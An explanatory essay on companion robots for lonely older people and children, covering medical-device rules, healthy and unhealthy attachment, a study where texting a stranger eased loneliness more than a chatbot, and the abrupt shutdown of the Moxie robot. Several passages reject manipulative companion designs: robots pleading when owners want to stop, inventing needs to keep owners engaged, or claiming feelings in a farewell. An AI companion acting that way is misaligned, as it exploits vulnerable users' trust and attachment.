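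Whether a robot is a medical device depends mostly on what its maker says it is for. A robot that plays songs and chats is an ordinary consumer product. If the company advertises the same robot as a treatment for depression, or adds a function that screens for dementia, it will probably need to meet medical device rules in both Europe and the United States. Berlinger and colleagues mention that Washington State's Medicaid scheme began paying for ElliQ in 2026, but payment by a health programme doesn't determine whether a robot is a medical device.

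For a medical device, engineers need clinical evidence, a record of known risks, a way to report incidents, and control over software changes. Software changes are hard to control when a robot uses another company's language model, because that company may update or withdraw it. The team should settle the intended purpose before choosing the model, and marketing staff shouldn't add medical claims later.

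### When attachment becomes a problem

Being fond of a robot is not in itself a sign of harm. Yang and colleagues describe a study that followed 19 families for four years after they received a reading robot. Eighteen still had the robot even though their children had outgrown its books, and families went on charging it and displaying it at home.

Hours of use are also a poor warning sign. A housebound man may talk to his robot for three hours a day because he has little else to do. It is more worrying if he stops answering his sister's calls, stays up late talking to it or panics when the battery runs down. A robot can't detect most of this without watching him more closely than it should. A short monthly conversation with him, and with his sister if he agrees, would reveal more.

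For children, Yang and colleagues recommend showing parents how often the child uses the robot and flagging language that suggests strong attachment. Sharing usage totals seems reasonable, but analysing what a child confides is harder to defend, particularly when a ten-year-old thinks the conversation is private. A team could tell parents that use has doubled without telling them what the child said.

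The first protection is to design a robot that doesn't demand more attention than its job requires. ElliQ limits how often it starts a conversation each day but leaves the owner free to talk. This is better than limiting the owner's use, which could cut off a lonely person mid-conversation. The same reasoning rules out rewarding daily use or pleading when the owner wants to stop.

Intuition Robotics also promises not to use ElliQ's relationship with its owner to sell extra products. Some such selling is illegal in Europe. According to *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the AI Act bans AI systems that target older people with deceptive offers that cause them financial harm. An honest offer of a more expensive subscription could be legal and still exploit the owner's trust.

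The robot can also encourage contact with other people, as ElliQ does by suggesting a call to a relative or friend. The team should measure whether the user makes these calls, since prompts he always ignores are useless. They must also let him remove anyone from the people it suggests, because a reminder to ring a brother who died last month would be cruel.

Some situations need a human to respond. If a user talks about killing themselves, the robot should give a crisis number and offer to place the call. The team must decide who else will respond, at what hours and with what permission. A promise that "someone will be in touch" is dangerous if nobody reads the alerts at weekends.

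Children need stricter limits. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media for families, advises against AI toys for children aged five and under and urges caution up to age 12. In its poll, 22% of parents wanted such toys to act as companions and 56% said they did not. A company could therefore sell a robot that teaches reading or runs a game without calling it a best friend.

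### A stranger, a chatbot and a diary

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a University of British Columbia experiment that tested whether a supportive chatbot reduces loneliness. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The others wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Everyone completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and on day 15.

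Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the fall in their loneliness at around 9%. *No Better Than a Notebook*, a blog post by SmarterArticles (2026), puts the fall for the chatbot group at about 2%, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal. However, students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. A company that checked only how users felt after each chat would have thought Sam was working.

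Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. The experiment didn't vary how much support students could give, so this explanation is plausible but still needs testing. The human partner was also a fellow student who might become a real friend.

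Building a robot that asks its owner to look after it would be a mistake. The owner might feel needed, but he would also find it harder to stop using the robot, and its needs would be invented. Introducing two owners to each other would give each of them somebody who can really benefit from their kindness.

With about 99 students in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a small benefit from Sam. Li and Dunn's team also stress that the result doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. Sam was there to be a friend, and a chatbot that instead helped a shy student find a club and rehearse what to say there might do better.

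### People with nobody to text

First-year students are surrounded by possible friends, but an 88-year-old who can't leave her flat and has outlived most of her friends may have only a robot to talk to in the evening. Dunn herself says that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as older adults.

Evidence for this is thin. Berlinger and colleagues note that long-term data on older adults' use of AI tools don't yet exist. The survey by ElliQ's maker had no comparison group. The trial of a robotic pet with older people at home found no significant effect, but the pet couldn't talk. We therefore can't infer much from either study about what a good talking companion would do for her.

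The better mood after chatting with Sam supports a more modest claim. A conversation that makes an otherwise silent evening more pleasant is worth something even if she is just as lonely at the end of the month. The company should then sell the robot as pleasant to talk to, not as a cure for loneliness.

"No human alternative" can also mean nobody has looked for one. The activity that beat the chatbot needed only a stranger and a phone, and a company with a thousand isolated customers could offer to pair them up for calls. Calls won't help someone who can't manage a phone or is frightened at three in the morning. A useful trial would recruit isolated older people and give some a talking companion, some a regular call from another older person, and some both. If the companion helped only those who had no calls, it would be reasonable to offer it to people the calls can't reach, but the result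 would be a poor reason to cancel anyone's visits.

### The closure of Moxie

Moxie, a $799 robot for children aged five to ten, told jokes, played games and talked with children about their interests and feelings. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that all of this needed a constant connection to the cloud service of Moxie's maker, Embodied. The company announced in December 2024 that it was closing, after a lead investor withdrew from a funding round at the last minute.

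Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that the robots would probably stop working within days. The company offered no refunds, though it said it would try to prioritise recent buyers if someone bought its assets. Repairs and warranties would end, and no staff would be left to answer questions. Parents got a letter to help them explain the news to their children. Under its terms of service, Embodied didn't have to give any notice.

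On the same page, Embodied promised to delete all personal data when it dissolved. But if another company bought Embodied, the buyer would receive the data and decide how to use it under its own privacy policy. Children's conversations that parents had entrusted to Embodied could therefore pass to a company the parents had never heard of.

Videos of distressed children spread online. In one TikTok video, a child wailed, "I don't want her to leave", according to an extract in Longreads (2026) from Sara Harrison's MIT Technology Review article. A parent hoped the company would at least allow a couple of days to say goodbye.

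Embodied had told parents that Moxie's cloud services could not be replicated locally, but before the servers closed it released software that replicated some of them. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* described how to run the robot from a home computer. To use it, families had to install an update while the old servers were still running and then follow a technical guide. The company provided no support and directed them to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* reports that the servers shut down on 30 January 2025 and that OpenMoxie kept features such as daily missions and reading activities.

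Yang and colleagues dismiss OpenMoxie as damage control. That seems harsh on a team that saved some of the robots while its company was collapsing, but Yang and colleagues are right that it left families to solve a problem the company had created. Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rip Moxie*, based on the company's messages and users' reactions online. They argue that companies carefully design a child's first meeting with a robot and give the last one much less attention. With Moxie, parents had to do the technical work and explain to their children what was happening.

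### Planning the last day

OpenMoxie suggests that Moxie's dependence on Embodied's servers was at least partly a design choice. Yang and colleagues recommend building a robot in layers, so that it has all its functions with an internet connection, fewer on the home network alone, and a basic set with no network. For Moxie, the basic set might have been stored stories, simple games and the child's name.

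Giving customers notice before a service ends costs a company money when it has the least. In an invented example, a company has sold 10,000 robots and pays $3 a month per robot for servers and the language model. Six months of service costs $180,000, and two support workers at $6,000 a month each add $72,000. The total of $252,000 is about $25 per robot, or 3% of Moxie's price. Refunding every buyer at Moxie's price would cost almost $8 million. The example suggests that a small company could pay for six months of service and support even if it couldn't afford refunds. An independent trustee should hold the money, because creditors might otherwise take it. Amazon didn't need such a fund when it ended service for the business version of its wheeled robot Astro. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that Amazon promised customers their $2,349.99 back and a $300 credit.

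The team can write the ending into the requirements from the beginning and test it like any other function.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Basic functions work without the company | Unplug the router for a week and let a child use the robot |
| The company gives six months' notice and keeps the servers running | Have a lawyer check that creditors can't reach the fund |
| Families can take their data and erase the rest | Ask a parent with no technical training to do it in 20 minutes |
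| No buyer of the company gets the data without fresh consent | Simulate a sale and confirm that data stay locked until a parent agrees |
| Families can get help until the last day | Rehearse the closure with a few households |

The end of a service also needs to be designed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online communities of AI companion users, found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, while those who thought the change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. People who choose to leave may be readier to do so, but the findings are a reason to give a definite end date and let the child choose what to do in the final session. Embodied told parents both that the robot would stop within days and that the company was looking for ways to keep it going, which made its message harder to act on.

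*Does Siri Have a Soul* (2020) recounts how Jibo, a home robot, said goodbye to its owners with a last dance and the words "I've really enjoyed our time together". A child might like the dance, but the words claim a feeling. A robot could instead say, "Friday is the last day I'll work. What would you like to play?", which is honest and gives the child something to do. The way a robot moves as it shuts down also matters. *It was Tragic* (2025) found that people associated even an industrial robot's switch-off movement with death. The researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so the feeling may have passed quickly, but a team could easily try several movements and avoid one that looks like a collapse.

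Some people think the law should go further and force companies to keep companion robots running. Yang and colleagues asked 72 American adults about this after showing them a four-minute video of children upset about Moxie, and even then opinion was split almost evenly. Opponents said that a bankrupt company has no money to run servers, that the attachment was unhealthy, or that children have to learn about loss. The objection about money is the strongest, and it is why Yang and colleagues propose insurance, money held in reserve or a documented transition plan instead of a permanent duty. Children do have to learn about loss when pets and grandparents die, but that doesn't excuse a company that could have planned for six months' notice and instead told families to expect only days. The servers ran for about seven more weeks, but parents couldn't count on that.

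Even a robot whose software runs offline will eventually need repairs. When Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies for them, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). A company that leaves the market could publish its repair manuals and the designs of parts that wear out. The same paper warns that an update can also feel like a loss if it changes a companion's character enough. Before replacing the language model, a company could let owners try the new version for a week and, if they dislike it, go back to the old one for a few months.
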